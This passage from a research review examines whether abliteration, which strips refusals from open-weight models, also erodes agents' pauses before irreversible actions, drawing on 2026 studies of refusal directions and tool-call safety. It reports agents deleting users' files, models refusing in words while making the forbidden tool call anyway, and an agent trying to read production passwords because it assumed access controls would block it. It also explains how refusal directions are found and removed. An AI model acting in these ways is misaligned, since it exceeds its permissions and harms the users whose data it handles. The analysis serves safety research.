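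GPT-OSS-20B, which asked once in 239 runs of Pochampally's tasks, held back 97% of the time when it could see two matching records. Mistral Large 3 held back in 92% of runs even when there was only one match, which most users would find infuriating. How often a stock model hesitates therefore depends on the situation, particularly on whether the model can see the reason for doubt. An agent that lists the contents of "old_phone" and sees the names of thousands of photographs may be more likely to stop than one that sees only a size and a file count.

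An agent's hesitation also depends on what the user says. In another set of tasks, the user asked for an action such as deleting a folder, and the search showed that the folder contained one item. Among the 27 models that reliably acted when the folder was empty, agents went ahead in 67% of runs when the user said nothing about the contents, but in only 28% when the user wrongly said the folder was empty. The false claim seems to have given the agents something to check, whereas the user who only wants more disk space has made no such claim.

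Agents also vary in how often they make extra checks. When Zhao and colleagues raised GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model works through before it answers, the share of runs in which it opened the second record rose from under 10% to over 90%. It then acted in under 5% of runs. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, coding agents either did not inspect files they needed or misread them in up to 67.5% of file-management cases. If user reports are accurate, unaltered closed models also make such mistakes outside the laboratory. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* lists one report in which Claude Code deleted years of teaching materials while reorganising folders, and another in which it deleted a folder that the user had asked it to remove only if empty.

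The system prompt can matter more than any of this. In the tests above, it only described the agent's role. Zhao and colleagues also tried adding an instruction that, when several records match, the agent should report what it found and ask the user which to use instead of choosing. The average rate of acting on a counted second record fell from 54% to 9%. GPT-OSS-120B acted every time there was one match and never when there were two. Qwen3.5-27B became too cautious, acting in only 5% of runs with a single match. The instruction barely helped Llama 3.3 70B distinguish the two cases.

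### What an edit could take away

If a stock model rarely asks before acting, removing its refusals can't make it much less hesitant. Stock Llama 4 Maverick acts in 98% of runs with both matching records in view, so an uncensored version could hardly be more reckless with them. But DeepSeek V3.2 acts in only 3% of runs when the search counts a second record, so an edit that destroyed its hesitation could increase that rate thirtyfold.

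Comparing stock and uncensored models reveals little on tasks where the stock model rarely asks. If Qwen 3.6 27B asks in 12 of 209 runs and an uncensored variant asks in 6, the difference could easily be chance. Finding no difference on such tasks would be weak evidence that the edit is safe. Tasks on which the stock model usually stops are much more informative, and so are tests with a written rule in the system prompt, since many open-weight models hesitate mostly when told to.

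There are three main hypotheses about what happens to whatever hesitation a stock model has:

1. Refusal and hesitation share machinery. A model might have a general internal signal against going ahead, which leads to a question when it is weak and a refusal when it is strong. Abliteration would then weaken both, and edits that removed more refusals would also remove more questions.
2. Refusal and hesitation are separate. Refusal would depend on whether a request looks harmful, and hesitation on whether it is ambiguous or lacks permission. The uncensored variant would explain how to make nerve gas and still ask about the photographs.
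3. Hesitation suffers indirectly. The model could still ask, but something that used to prompt the question has changed. Its judgement might be different, so that it sees the photographs and no longer treats losing them as serious. Or the edit might have damaged its tool use, so that it botches the command to list the folder and never sees them.

The behaviour of stock models fits the second hypothesis best, but only loosely. In the tests by Ji and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in around 40% of runs and refused in at most 2.2%, so a model can ask often while rarely refusing. A single signal could still produce this pattern if vague but harmless requests rarely made it strong enough to trigger a refusal. Further training could also make a model ask less even if asking and refusing shared no internal mechanism.

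Indirect damage could also make an agent ask more questions, because a model that has become worse at using tools may get stuck and turn to the user for help. This would be safe but annoying. Telling these hypotheses apart therefore requires checking what the agent looked at first, as well as counting its questions. An agent that opens the folder, lists the photographs and deletes them anyway has a different fault from one that deletes them without opening the folder.

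## Whether refusing and asking share the same internal signals

If refusing and asking come from the same internal signal, their directions should overlap, and removing the refusal direction should also make the model less likely to ask. Several groups tested these predictions in 2026 on chat models that answer questions rather than on agents that delete files, and their results conflict.

### Three reasons to hold back

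Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, studied abstention, which means withholding an answer, whether by refusing, by admitting ignorance or by asking the user to clarify. They looked for a separate direction for each of three reasons to abstain. To keep topic and style out of the directions, the researchers built pairs that share a template and differ only in the part that matters:

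| Reason to abstain | Model should abstain | Model should answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | When did the film *Casino Royale* come out? | When did the 2006 film *Casino Royale* come out? |
| Missing knowledge | Who wrote *Starlight Reverie*? (an invented novel) | Who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*? |
| Harm | A tutorial on picking a front-door lock | A tutorial on drafting a weekly meal plan |

They computed each direction from 64 pairs, using the same difference of averages that gives the refusal direction, and tested it on another 128 pairs. They did most of the work on Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, and used Llama-3.2-3B as a check.

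To test whether the directions control behaviour, the researchers steered the model by adding a fixed amount of a direction to the residual stream at one layer, or subtracting it, while the model processed a question. Subtracting any of the three directions made the model abstain less for the corresponding reason, and adding it made the model abstain on questions it could have answered. These effects occurred mainly in the middle layers. Random directions had no systematic effect.

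In one example, Qwen3-4B was asked when "the bill" was introduced to the Pledge of Allegiance and confidently gave a wrong answer. When the researchers added the ambiguity direction, its reasoning mentioned that there were several such laws, and it responded with a question about which one the user meant. So at least one small model has a direction that can produce a clarifying question, and abliteration could damage that direction.

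### How far the directions overlap

The cosine between two directions measures their overlap. It is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. For directions of length 1, the cosine c is their dot product, so projecting the harm direction r out of another direction t leaves t − cr. The squared length of this remainder is 1 − 2c² + c² = 1 − c², so its length is √(1 − c²).

For ambiguity and harm, Itai and colleagues measured a cosine of 0.092. Its square is about 0.0085, and the square root of 0.9915 is about 0.996, so the ambiguity direction would keep 99.6% of its length. The same calculation for all three pairs gives:

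| Pair of directions | Cosine | Length left after projecting one out of the other (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity and harm | 0.092 | 99.6 |
| Ambiguity and missing knowledge | 0.163 | 98.7 |
| Missing knowledge and harm | 0.190 | 98.2 |

These losses are far smaller than the 40% in the earlier worked example, where the cosine was 0.8. The overlap is still probably not due to chance, because random directions in Qwen3-4B's 2,560-dimensional residual stream typically have cosines within about 0.02 of zero.

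There are two reasons not to rely too heavily on the figure of 0.092. First, the directions come from different layers (20 for ambiguity, 19 for missing knowledge and 17 for harm), because the researchers took each one from the layer where it worked best. Second, abliteration usually removes one direction from every layer, so the relevant comparison is between that direction and the ambiguity signal at each layer.

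The ambiguity direction is also the least well defined. In the middle layers, harmful and harmless prompts formed clearly separate groups, but ambiguous and clear questions did not. A direction measured imprecisely tends to look unrelated to other directions, so 0.092 may understate the true overlap.

### Why steering spills over

The steering results suggest a closer connection than the cosines do. When Itai and colleagues steered with the harm direction, the model's abstention also changed on ambiguous questions and on questions beyond its knowledge. They plot these effects for each layer, but they don't state in the text how large the overall effect on ambiguous questions was or whether abstention on them always fell. The results are therefore evidence of spillover, but they don't show how much less often an uncensored model would ask questions.

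Their main example of spillover concerns missing knowledge. The model was asked who plays Susie Trenton in the film *When We First Met*, which has no such character. The unaltered model didn't recall her and expressed uncertainty. With the harm direction subtracted, it invented an actress, Emily Lacey. The question is harmless, so this wasn't simply the removal of a refusal.

The spillover was also lopsided. Subtracting the ambiguity direction reduced abstention on questions beyond the model's knowledge but barely affected its refusals of harmful requests. Steering with the harm direction affected abstention on both ambiguous questions and questions beyond the model's knowledge, which could make it harder to remove refusals without also losing clarifying questions.

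Pushing a model along one direction can affect behaviour linked to another direction that barely overlaps with it, partly because the push is large. Subtracting 16 units of the harm direction, as in the main experiments, also moves the model about 3 units against the missing-knowledge direction (cosine 0.190) and about 1.5 units against the ambiguity direction (cosine 0.092). These shifts are small, but they could change the outcome when the model was already close to answering.

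Later layers can also combine signals that start out separate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model asks a clarifying question whenever its ambiguity and harm signals add up to more than 5, and that the two signals are at right angles (cosine 0). An ambiguous but harmless request has an ambiguity signal of 6 and a harm signal of 1, so the total is 7 and the model asks. Subtracting 16 from the harm signal lowers the total to −9, so the model stops asking even though its ambiguity signal is still 6.

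*Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages, cites work by Wollschläger and others, who concluded that researchers must account for nonlinear effects as well as angles before calling two mechanisms distinct.

### Subtracting a direction is not abliteration

Abliteration removes only as much of the refusal direction as a vector contains, so in the invented example it would set the harm signal to 0:

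| Request | Ambiguity signal | Harm signal | Total before | Total after subtracting 16 | Total after projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very ambiguous, harmless | 6 | 1 | 7 | −9 | 6 |
| Slightly ambiguous, harmless | 4.5 | 1 | 5.5 | −10.5 | 4.5 |
| Clear, harmful | 0 | 20 | 20 | 4 | 0 |

After projection, the model still asks about the very ambiguous request. It stops asking about the slightly ambiguous one, which it had asked about only because of the small harm signal. If real models work similarly, abliterated models would mostly keep asking about clearly ambiguous requests but stop asking about borderline ones. A request to free up disk space might be borderline, if the model treats the possible loss of photographs as slightly dangerous.

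Subtraction can also push a model into a state that no normal prompt would produce. At 32 units, more than a tenth of Qwen3-4B's answers broke down into repetition or similar failures in some settings, so the model may have invented the actress partly because the subtraction was too strong. Most abliteration computes directions from unrelated sets of prompts, and Itai and colleagues found that such directions had weaker effects than their own at the same strength.

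However, abliteration is stronger in one respect. Arditi and colleagues removed their direction at every layer, whereas the researchers in these experiments steered at one layer at a time, so later layers could write the harm signal back into the residual stream.

### What happened when researchers removed the direction

Only experiments that actually project out the refusal direction can settle how much abliteration affects other behaviors. Aaliyan ran one on Llama-3.1-8B in the 2026 workshop paper *Two Refusals or One?*. Removing the safety direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 16%. Abstention on questions the model lacked the knowledge to answer went from 82% to 88%, a change that could easily be chance. The safety and abstention directions had an average cosine of 0.049 across the layers, with a maximum of 0.183.

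That is good evidence that a model can stop refusing and still admit ignorance. Aaliyan also checked quantized copies, which many people use at home, and found that compression left both directions almost unchanged. But the experiment covered missing knowledge, not ambiguity. Also, although a simple classifier predicted from the activations with 100% accuracy whether the model had the knowledge to answer, removing the missing-knowledge direction only weakly affected the model's behaviour. The direction that Aaliyan compared with the safety direction may therefore not be what makes the model abstain.

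*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing requests that call for a clarifying question. It covers 11 kinds of prompt that a model should not simply comply with, including incomplete requests and indeterminate ones, which are too ambiguous to answer. The researchers computed a direction from safety prompts and projected it out of the residual stream at every layer. For each kind of prompt, they tested 47 examples that stock Gemma-2-9B had declined.

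After the projection, Gemma declined none of the hate-speech or crime prompts, but it still declined 34% of the incomplete requests and 45% of the indeterminate ones. Refusals of these requests were harder to remove than safety refusals, but an edit aimed at safety still removed about two thirds of the refusals for incomplete requests and over half of those for indeterminate ones.

After the same treatment, Llama-3-8B declined 11% of the incomplete requests and Qwen-7B declined 15%. These figures may overstate the drop, because the researchers chose the prompts based on Gemma's behaviour and the other two models may not have declined all of them before the treatment.

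A second test avoided this problem by using only prompts that the model in question had declined. It grouped incomplete and indeterminate requests with two other kinds, requests that treat the model as a person and requests that need abilities it lacks. A safety direction computed from 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts had these effects:

| Stock model | Refusals on safety or policy grounds removed (%) | Refusals of incomplete, indeterminate, personal or unsupported requests removed (%) |
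|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 95.7 | 25.0 |
| Qwen-7B-Chat | 92.4 | 75.7 |

Gemma lost far fewer of its other refusals here than in the first test, and it isn't clear why. Qwen lost three quarters of its own. On these numbers, the shared-machinery hypothesis describes Qwen fairly well but Gemma poorly, so a result from one model family may not carry over to another.

Part of the loss may also be harmless, because Joad and colleagues used an automatic classifier that sorts responses into refusals and compliance. If someone asks for a summary of a document but forgets to attach it, the stock model might decline and the edited model might ask for the document. The classifier could count this as a lost refusal, although most users would prefer to be asked. The edited model might equally have invented a document and summarised it. Researchers would have to read the responses to tell which happened.

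### Why the measured overlap varies so much

Angles between directions depend heavily on the prompts used. Joad and colleagues found a cosine of 0.127 between Gemma's safety direction and its direction for incomplete requests with one set of harmful prompts, and 0.550 with another. Projecting out the safety direction would leave 99% of the incomplete-request direction's length in the first case and 84% in the second.

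The second set came from the same collection as the incomplete requests, so both directions probably picked up some of that collection's style. But projecting out the safety direction with the low cosine eliminated only 1.8% of Gemma's refusals across all 11 kinds of prompt. That makes it a poor choice for abliteration, so its low overlap is only weak evidence that abliteration would leave asking intact.

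*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest cosines, from 0.699 to 0.794, between the directions for refusing for lack of knowledge and refusing on safety grounds. It covers six models, three stock and three with extra refusal training. At those cosines, projecting out the safety direction would leave 61% to 72% of the knowledge direction's length.

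Son and colleagues reported the layer with the greatest overlap, but that choice can't explain the whole difference between the two studies, because Aaliyan found no layer in Llama-3.1-8B with a cosine above 0.183. Differences between models can't explain it either, because both studies included Gemma-2-9B, and its cosine was 0.711 in one and 0.123 in the other.

The prompts are a more likely cause. Son and colleagues built 213 sets of four prompts on the same topic. In a typical set, one prompt asks for the phone number of someone who doesn't exist, another asks for the number of a real and sensitive target, and the other two are similar requests that the model can answer. Many topics were delicate, such as forged documents, surveillance and malware. A model may decline to look up an invented person's number partly because the request resembles a privacy violation, which a question about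 who wrote an invented novel does not. In that case, the "knowledge" direction would contain some safety refusal.

Son and colleagues also kept only prompts that all six models refused, whereas Itai and colleagues sorted prompts by whether the model should abstain, regardless of whether it did. A model can answer a question even when its activations indicate a problem with it. In *abstention geometry knowledge and behaviour are dissociable*, a LessWrong post, a simple classifier predicted from Llama 3.1 8B's activations whether a question was answerable with 97.4% accuracy, but the model abstained on only 24.4% of the unanswerable ones. Directions computed by Itai and colleagues' method may therefore mostly capture the reason to abstain, while Son and colleagues' directions may mostly capture the refusal itself.

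This can't be the full explanation, since Joad and colleagues also used prompts that the model had declined and still got widely varying angles. The difference of averages is an imprecise measure. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that in Qwen3-1.7B this difference picked up the topics of the questions and how recent their subjects were, whereas a trained classifier isolated the opening words of the refusal.

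### Separate reasons, a shared decision

Most of these results are consistent with a model having largely separate signals for harm, ambiguity and missing knowledge, which later feed into a partly shared decision to hold back. Son and colleagues suggest something similar for the two kinds of refusal they studied, in which the model first commits to refusing and then determines the reason in its last layers.

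Translated into words, the shared component favoured "sorry" and "regret" over "yes" and "sure". The component that differed favoured words about availability for knowledge refusals and words such as "illegal" and "privacy" for safety refusals. A classifier trained to recognise safety refusals also recognised knowledge refusals with 80% to 86% accuracy, but one trained on knowledge refusals recognised safety refusals with only 58% to 63% accuracy, little better than guessing. The safety direction therefore seems to contain more of the shared component. The steering experiments only added directions, so they don't show what removing one would do.

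Joad and colleagues found further signs of a shared decision. Adding almost any of their 11 directions made the models refuse nearly everything, but the style of the refusals differed. The safety directions, for instance, produced refusals about illegality and harm, while in a sample response for the incomplete-request direction, the model said it didn't understand and asked for more context.

If this picture is right, the side effects of abliteration depend on which part of the process the edit removes. Removing the harm signal before it reaches the shared decision would leave the model's other reasons for holding back mostly intact, but removing the decision itself would weaken all of them. The usual selection step picks the direction that best controls refusal, which could well include the shared decision.

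### From withholding an answer to asking before a deletion

The four studies that compared these directions all used questions and requests in a chat, and none tested an agent that was about to delete something. Their models had 9 billion parameters or fewer, and many of the models people run as agents are much larger.

An agent's clarifying question resembles what Itai and colleagues studied. If the user asks it to delete "the old folder" and there are two, the request is ambiguous in the same way as the question about *Casino Royale*. A confirmation request is different because it can follow a clear instruction, as when the user asks the agent to delete "old_phone" and the agent has already listed the folder's contents. The agent knows what it would delete, and deleting the user's own files isn't harmful. The remaining reason to pause is that deletion is permanent and the user may have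 forgotten about the photographs in it. None of the directions above represents that reason.

The shared decision might not cover confirmation requests either. Abstaining ends the exchange, usually with an apology, whereas a confirmation request is a step in a task the agent is still carrying out. "This folder contains 4,000 photographs. Delete it?" has little in common with "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that". But both responses require the model to hold back from the obvious next step, and the shared decision may control exactly that.

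Researchers could test this by collecting many cases in which a stock agent paused before an irreversible action and many similar cases in which it went ahead. The reservation tasks from the previous section could supply both, since GPT-OSS-120B separated the two kinds of case perfectly once it was instructed to ask. The difference between the average activations in the two groups would give a direction for pausing. Researchers could then measure the angle between this direction and the refusal direction, project out the refusal direction, and count how often the agent still paused.

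## What the refusal direction does when the model can act

People who abliterate a model usually find its refusal direction in chat, but an agent also makes tool calls. If the refusal direction has little influence on tool calls, removing it may not change them much. Four studies from 2026 tested whether refusal in chat carries over to tool calls, and three of them also examined the models' activations.

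### Refusing in words and acting anyway

For *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026), Gupta, Saha and colleagues wrote 2,304 prompts set in finance, healthcare, education and law, half of them harmful and half harmless. Each request came in three forms: a plain chat message, a request to a model with tools, and a request to a model with tools in which the user also pressed it to comply. The tools could, for example, retrieve a patient's record or start a bank transfer. The researchers recorded the models' tool calls but did not run them.

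A program then checked each call against a list of 20 forbidden actions. It flagged calls that, for instance, requested protected health data or left a required approval blank. The same rules flagged only 1.4% to 3.4% of the runs with harmless requests, so false alarms explain little of the results below.

| Stock model | Harmful requests refused in chat (%) | Share of those that led to an unsafe call with tools (%) |
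|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75 | 52 |
| Mistral-7B | 44 | 29 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76 | 23 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63 | 13 |
| Command R 7B | 67 | 10 |

These figures come from the version without pressure. With pressure, Qwen's second figure rose to 66% and Mistral's to 35%, while the other three models' figures stayed the same or fell slightly. Refusal in chat was a poor guide to behaviour with tools. Qwen and Llama refused about equally often, but Qwen was more than twice as likely to go on to make an unsafe call.

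In one run, a user asked Gemma to "quietly pull" a patient's full record without an access request. Gemma replied that this would violate the patient's privacy, then offered to retrieve the record if the user provided the patient's ID. In the same turn, it called the record tool with a made-up ID and requested protected data. Similarly, Llama asked a user to confirm their authorisation while already making the tool call for a bank client's details.

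In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) found that seven smaller open-weight models wrote refusals alongside 33.6% of the tool calls they made in response to harmful requests. The models' only tool fetched a web page, so no call could destroy anything. But the Gemma and Llama examples suggest that a model can also act while asking a question. An agent could ask whether to delete "old_phone" and send the delete command before the user answers.

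### Models that look safe because they do little

In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) ran a similar test on six larger models, including the open-weight DeepSeek V3.2 and the closed Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the system prompt had no special safety instructions, Claude avoided forbidden calls in 80% of runs with harmful requests. The other five models did so in 21% to 33%.

Most of Claude's lead came from not using tools. It made no tool call in 74% of these runs, compared with 7% for DeepSeek. Among runs with at least one call, the six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time.

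DeepSeek's results show that the simple safe rate can be misleading. A system prompt that encouraged tool use raised DeepSeek's safe rate from 21% to 50%, apparently because the model used tools less. The share of runs without any tool call rose from 7% to 35%, while the safe rate among runs with a call rose only from 14% to 22%. Cartagena and Teixeira couldn't explain why the prompt had this effect.

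Command R's low figure in the first table has a similar cause. It called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. It also used tools on 40% of harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama.

A fair comparison between a stock model and its uncensored variant has to count how often each model acts as well as how often it does damage. If the edit that removes refusals also makes the model worse at using tools, the model will delete fewer things by mistake because it does less of everything. If the edit makes the model more willing to use tools, accidents could increase even though each call is as careful as before.

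### Recognising harm without refusing

Gupta and colleagues also measured how far each model's activations extended along its refusal direction just before it responded. In four of the five models, all except Llama, the activations extended less far when tools were available.

Low activation also predicted unsafe calls. The researchers measured how well it did so with the AUC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen run with an unsafe call has lower activation than a randomly chosen run without one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The scores ranged from 0.76 for Mistral to 0.86 for Llama, which is good but far from perfect.

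To test whether activation along the refusal direction causes unsafe calls or only predicts them, the researchers reset it in runs with tools to its value in the matching chat run. This prevented 13% to 34% of unsafe calls in four models and 90% in Gemma, which had made few to begin with. In those cases, the model usually made no call at all rather than a safer one. Of the calls the models still made, 80% to 96% were unsafe.

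Gupta and colleagues conclude that the refusal direction mainly affects whether a model acts, not how safely it acts. That makes it a crude safety control, but it is also a reason to worry that removing the direction may make a model less likely to pause, because pausing is a decision not to act yet.

Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, investigated which part of the switch from chat to tool use weakens refusal. They gave eight open-weight models the same harmful tasks under several conditions. In one condition, they let the models see the tools but told them to answer in ordinary prose.

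| Stock model | Refused, no tools (%) | Refused, tools visible but told to write prose (%) | Refused, told to use tools (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1 | 55.1 | 9.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8 | 81.1 | 29.5 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 72.5 | 64.2 | 45.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1 | 78.7 | 53.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2 | 71.5 | 60.7 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5 | 85.7 | 67.3 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5 | 87.1 | 78.0 |
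| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.8 | 88.9 | 79.4 |

Just showing the model the tools accounted for 23% to 62% of the total drop. Without tools, a system prompt describing the model as an autonomous assistant had little effect. The measurements aren't perfectly comparable, because a language model judged the chat answers, while a program checked the tool runs only for the harmful call, so a clarifying question there would have counted as a refusal.

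When the models had tools, a direction computed from their activations on chat prompts still separated harmful from harmless requests, with an AUC of 0.76 to 0.91. In chat, the models refused even requests that scored as only mildly harmful along this direction, but with tools they mostly refused only those that scored as very harmful. Among the third of requests that scored as least harmful, refusal rates were 43 to 98 percentage points lower with tools than in chat.

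Rodríguez and colleagues also cast some doubt on the idea that tools specifically weaken the harm signal. When tools were present, activations shifted along the harm direction, but no more than along typical random directions. Tools seem to change activations in general, which may partly explain the drop that Gupta and colleagues measured.

### Removing the direction from a model with tools

Gupta and colleagues then projected out each model's refusal direction at every layer, as abliteration does. They counted refusals in chat, and separately counted tool calls in response to 200 harmful requests per model:

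| Model | Refused in chat, before → after (%) | Called any tool, before → after (%) | Unsafe share of calls, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 78 → 94 | 59 → 37 | 78 → 64 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 71 → 59 | 74 → 57 | 61 → 64 |
| Mistral-7B | 49 → 33 | 43 → 47 | 77 → 74 |
| Command R 7B | 68 → 33 | 14 → 23 | 89 → 78 |

Gemma is missing from the table because removing its refusal direction made it write gibberish. It made no tool calls after the edit, so it made no unsafe ones. With a corrected version of the direction, it wrote coherent text and refused every harmful chat request, up from 66%.

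Removing a refusal direction unexpectedly made Qwen and Gemma refuse more. Gupta and colleagues don't explain why, but the most likely cause is that these directions contained a lot besides refusal. Removing a random direction hardly changed either model's refusal rate, so the increase was not a general effect of removing something. Adding the refusal direction to Qwen also raised refusals, and the model then refused a third of harmless prompts. Since both adding and removing it increased refusals, Qwen's direction is clearly not a simple switch for refusal.

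The selection method probably contributed. The researchers automatically picked the layer where the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts were furthest apart, within a band from 35% to 85% of the way through the model. All five choices were at 81% to 84%, near the end of that band. Activations usually grow as layers add to the residual stream, so choosing the largest gap tends to favour late layers. In those layers, much of the activation may concern the words the model is about to write. Removing a direction found there could disrupt detailed answers more than short, familiar refusals, though nobody has tested this explanation.

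Arditi and colleagues guarded against such damage by measuring how much an edit changes a model's next-token predictions on harmless prompts. They used the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ, and rejected directions that scored 0.1 or more. Of the five directions here, only Command R's passed, with 0.04. Mistral's scored 0.25, Llama's 0.28, Qwen's 1.59 and Gemma's 11.34. Directions from several other layers in Qwen and Llama would have passed, but no candidate in Mistral or Gemma did.

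These edited models are therefore an imperfect stand-in for the abliterated models people download. Someone who made a Qwen variant that still refused 94% of harmful requests would discard it and try other settings. Qwen3-14B may also be unusually hard to edit, since the edit by Hadetskyi and colleagues barely reduced its refusals.

Command R is the most informative case. The edit halved its refusals in chat, as someone making an uncensored variant would want, but also made it more willing to act on harmful requests. Out of 200 such requests, it called a tool on 46, up from 27, and made an unsafe call on 36, up from 24, so most of the extra calls were unsafe. This is only one small model, and the increase in unsafe calls could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 10 percentage points.

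The edit increased tool use in Command R and reduced it in Qwen. The angle between the refusal direction computed from chat and the one computed from prompts with tools wouldn't have predicted this. In Command R, the cosine between the two was 0.39, so projecting out the chat direction would leave 92% of the tool direction's length. In Qwen, the cosine was 0.74, so it would leave 67%.

Other experiments also suggest that refusal in chat and refusal with tools are connected. Rodríguez and colleagues took refusal directions that separated harmful requests the model had refused from ones it had carried out, and removed them by increasing amounts. In every model where both kinds of refusal broke down, refusal with tools broke down first. They call this result suggestive, because a direction may suit one setting better than the other. If the same order holds for abliteration, a variant that no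 longer refuses in chat has probably stopped refusing with tools too.

Nawal and colleagues shifted activations along the refusal direction they had found in chat and compared the effect with that of a random direction. Tool calling fell by 71.4 points in Mistral-Nemo, 33.3 in Hermes-3 and 5.8 in Llama-3.1-8B, but rose by 11.9 in Qwen2.5-7B. The other three models gave no usable result. The direction can affect tool calls, but its effect in one model is a poor predictor of its effect in another.

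They also trained the models further on 80 written refusals and 80 ordinary answers, none of which included tool calls. Three of the models then called the tool less often on harmful requests, by 20 to 62 points, but still called it on at least 94% of harmless ones. In other models the training damaged tool use generally, and Granite and Mistral-7B stopped calling the tool even for harmless requests. Each model had only one training run, but the results show that training on chat answers alone can change when a model acts. Training a model to stop refusing, which is the reverse of this experiment, might do so as well.

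### Harmless requests and destructive steps

Nearly all of these results involve harmful requests. In the accident case, the user asks for more disk space and the agent chooses a destructive way to provide it. A model can judge a harmful request as soon as it reads it, but the danger in the disk task may not appear until many steps later, when the agent finds "old_phone".

This difference weakens the case that removing refusals causes accidents. Models with tools mostly refuse only requests that register as very harmful, and a request to free up disk space should register as barely harmful. Removing refusals would then do little to reduce the photographs' protection. There would also be little of the refusal direction for the projection to subtract.

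Cartagena and Teixeira included harmless requests as a check, and these produced the closest thing to an accident in these studies. The models made forbidden calls in 3.8% of the 3,887 runs with harmless requests. DeepSeek did so in 14.2% of its runs and Claude in none. In one run, the user asked DeepSeek to check a single logging setting. It found the value, then requested the entire configuration, which could have exposed passwords. Nobody had altered DeepSeek's refusals, and the request contained nothing to refuse. A system prompt that encouraged tool use raised the overall rate of forbidden calls from 1.8% to 7.7%, so an instruction to be proactive can cause this kind of overreach without any edit to the weights.

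Recognising a danger doesn't guarantee restraint either. According to a rough keyword classifier, Claude identified the risk in its reasoning in 222 of the 254 runs in which it made a forbidden call. In one run, it recognised an attempt to manipulate it and resolved to follow proper security practice. It then tried to read four production passwords and keys, reasoning that the system's access controls would stop it if necessary, which they did. On a home computer where the user has turned off approvals, nothing would stop a deletion attempted on the same assumption.

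The effect on willingness to act is the finding most likely to carry over to accidents. When Gupta and colleagues added enough of the refusal direction to stop nearly all of Mistral's harmful calls, its tool use on harmless requests also fell, from 51% to 5%. Adding that much might suppress tool use for other reasons, and removing the direction doesn't necessarily have the opposite effect. Gupta and colleagues counted the edited models' tool calls only on harmful requests.

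Nawal and colleagues did test removal on milder requests, although they removed a related direction. It separated requests for a harmful operation, such as explaining how to produce a drug, from requests for a neutral one, such as describing the drug. Removing it increased tool calls on harmful requests by 2.0 to 9.5 points in four of seven models. On neutral requests, tool calling changed by less than 1.5 points in six models, but most of these already called the tool nearly every time, so their rates had little room to rise. The seventh, Mistral-7B, had rarely called the tool, and its rate rose by 4.8 points.

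That small increase suggests that an edit aimed at harmful requests can also make a model more likely to act on harmless ones. The risk to the photographs would depend on which tools the agent used more. The tool in this experiment only read web pages. An agent more likely to use its tools might open "old_phone" before deciding whether to delete it, or might delete it sooner.

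## How judgement changes in tasks that trigger no refusal

Abliteration could also weaken hesitation indirectly, by changing how a model judges evidence and risk. Researchers can test this by giving matched models a task that never triggers refusals, because the loss of refusals then can't explain a difference between them.

### Forecasting Polish shares

In July 2026, a single author published a preprint on such a test, based on the Warsaw stock exchange. Each model played a manager who read analysts' briefs and a debate transcript about a company, then predicted whether its share price would rise or fall that week. The model also had to explain its decision, state its confidence and criticise its own reasoning. The researcher had saved the briefs, transcripts and prompt in advance, so every model worked from the same material.

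The test ran Gemma-4-26B-A4B, Qwen3-30B-A3B and an abliterated variant of each on 60 companies over 18 weeks. Each model made every call five times, for 5,400 calls per model and 21,600 in total. The stock models refused none of their 10,800 calls.

Weekly share prices are close to unpredictable, so no model could do well through skill. A consistent difference between an unmodified model and its variant would therefore reflect inclination rather than ability.

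| Measure | Change in Gemma after abliteration | Change in Qwen after abliteration |
|---|---|---|
| Share of "up" calls | +12.2 points | +7.4 points |
| Uncertainty words per 100 words of self-criticism | 3.68 → 2.73 | 3.46 → 1.29 |
| Length of justifications | Longer | Longer |
| Stated confidence | Slightly lower | Higher by 0.109 |
| Consistency across repeated calls | About the same | About the same |

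Share prices tend to rise and fall together, so the 5,400 calls amount to far fewer than 5,400 independent observations. To allow for this, the researcher used whole weeks as the units when calculating confidence intervals. For the first three measures, the intervals excluded zero in both pairs. The intervals for the two changes in confidence didn't overlap, so the same kind of edit seems to have affected the two models differently.

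The rise in "up" calls is the most trustworthy result because the researcher preregistered it, which means writing down the prediction and the analysis before collecting the data. It was the only preregistered endpoint that the data confirmed. The results for uncertainty words and length are exploratory and need a fresh test, because a researcher who looks at many features of the answers will probably find some that changed by chance.

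An earlier pilot suggested that abliteration removes doubt and leaves fewer low-confidence answers. The main experiment did not replicate this finding. The abliterated Gemma expressed more numerical doubt than the stock model, though it used fewer words to express doubt.

### Optimism, lost restraint or a habit of saying yes

A rising market can't explain the extra "up" calls, because the unmodified models and their variants were tested on the same market. The gap also persisted in weeks when the market fell, at 9.0 points for Gemma and 10.3 for Qwen. In each pair, the variant made more "up" calls in 16 of the 18 weeks.

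The variants don't seem to have been broken, either. Every answer was in the required format, and the researcher's checks of basic ability showed no decline that could explain the shift.

The abliterated Gemma's optimism brought no overall gain. Its calls would have returned an average of 0.57% in rising weeks and lost 0.61% in falling weeks, while the stock model's would have returned close to zero in both. No model beat buying and holding the shares. If the same optimism carried over to clearing duplicate folders from hard drives, the abliterated model would look better than the stock model as long as the folders really were duplicates.

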